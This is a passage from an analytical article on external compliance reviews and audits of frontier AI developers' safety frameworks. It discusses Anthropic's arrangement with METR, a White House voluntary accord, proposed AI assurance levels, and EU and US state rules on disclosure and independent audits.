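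Anthropic has to obtain a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability requirement "a very high bar". A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

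Anthropic has worked with METR on several reviews of its Risk Reports over the past year, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Those may be sound reasons, but they mean readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can ask them to redact certain categories of information but can't veto publication.

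Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. This arrangement removes the most obvious reason to be lenient, although METR still needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where officials work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Critics quoted in the same report worry about conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation.

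Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September. Nolan (2026) reported that month, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that their access would be permanent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea, but by 19 October OpenAI had not announced a plan to bring in evaluators, IT之家 reported.

Six other companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made a looser promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding,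 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord may not produce many compliance reviews either. As Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could satisfy that wording by hiring a firm to test its models, without asking anyone to check whether it follows its safety framework.

### A broader kind of audit

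In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, set out a much more ambitious plan. At least five people who wrote the compliance review paper worked on it, including Brundage and Homewood, but Lidiard did not. Under the plan, auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security. They would also judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, including the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. A compliance review of a safety framework would therefore be one part of a frontier AI audit.

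The audit would also cover more kinds of harm than most safety frameworks do: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Since some audits are more thorough than others, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a result deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
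| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; relies heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More internal information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

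A label like this would have helped with the 2025 paper's three packages, because a company that chose the minimalist package would have had to admit how little the review covered.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They recommend periodic in-depth checks, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. An annual review alone could be out of date within weeks.

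They go further than the 2025 paper on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a job in the industry. A new body would oversee the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of American public companies. These remedies are sensible, but most need a government or the whole industry to act, so a single company that wanted a review soon would find the 2025 paper more useful.

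The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, gave the companies' view in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments. The report presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's own work, for use where appropriate, which leaves the company to decide when it needs an outsider. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own criteria and widen the scope if they found a problem. This is harder for a company to accept, but much more likely to turn up something it had missed.

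### What the law requires

The European Union came close to requiring compliance reviews but lets companies do the checking themselves. Homewood and colleagues noted that the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks. The final code, from July 2025, asks signatories to assess their adherence at least once a year and explain any lapses. But it also calls for independent outsiders to help evaluate the most capable models, with some exceptions.

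METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, shows how a company might put this into practice. The August version lists external assessments of models separately from regular assessments of the framework. The EU goes further in its Digital Services Act, which requires certain large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent compliance audits.

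US states have moved first, mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These duties don't require an independent reviewer inside the company.

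SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise in that framework can be illegal. But a voluntary review may cover different promises from the ones the law enforces. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The annual review it has promised covers the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could pass that review without any outsider having checked the compliance framework.

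Illinois is the first state to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, required by SB 315, start in 2028. Their effect will depend on whether auditors may question the content of a company's framework or only check whether the company follows it.

A company that faces penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to write easier ones. Even without a penalty, companies sometimes relax rules they find difficult. After Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for evaluations in 2024, it extended the interval to six months. It said this would avoid rushed work, which is plausible, but the change also made the deadline much easier to meet. Its 2026 policy describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments", so a compliance reviewer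 would have little basis for faulting the company if it missed them.

SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its framework with a justification, so journalists and researchers can compare the versions. This probably deters the most blatant attempts to weaken a framework, but it does little about one that was vague from the start.

It would be better to check companies against an outside standard as well as their own promises, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Companies would then gain less from wording their promises cautiously, because an auditor could still fault their practices. Someone outside the industry would need to set a minimum, so that the standard doesn't depend only on what other companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards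 across the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing requirements and embedded evaluators. Anthropic has an interest in such a law, since it would impose on competitors some of the burdens Anthropic has already accepted. The law would also make the checks harder to abandon when they became inconvenient.

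The UK, whose AI policy is Lidiard's stated field, appears to have no law requiring frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework, commission an outside review or give evaluators access. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but the government has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. AISI tests models with the agreement of companies such as Anthropic, and it also helps to fund METR, according to IT之家. British public money therefore supports some of the closest outside scrutiny of an American AI company.
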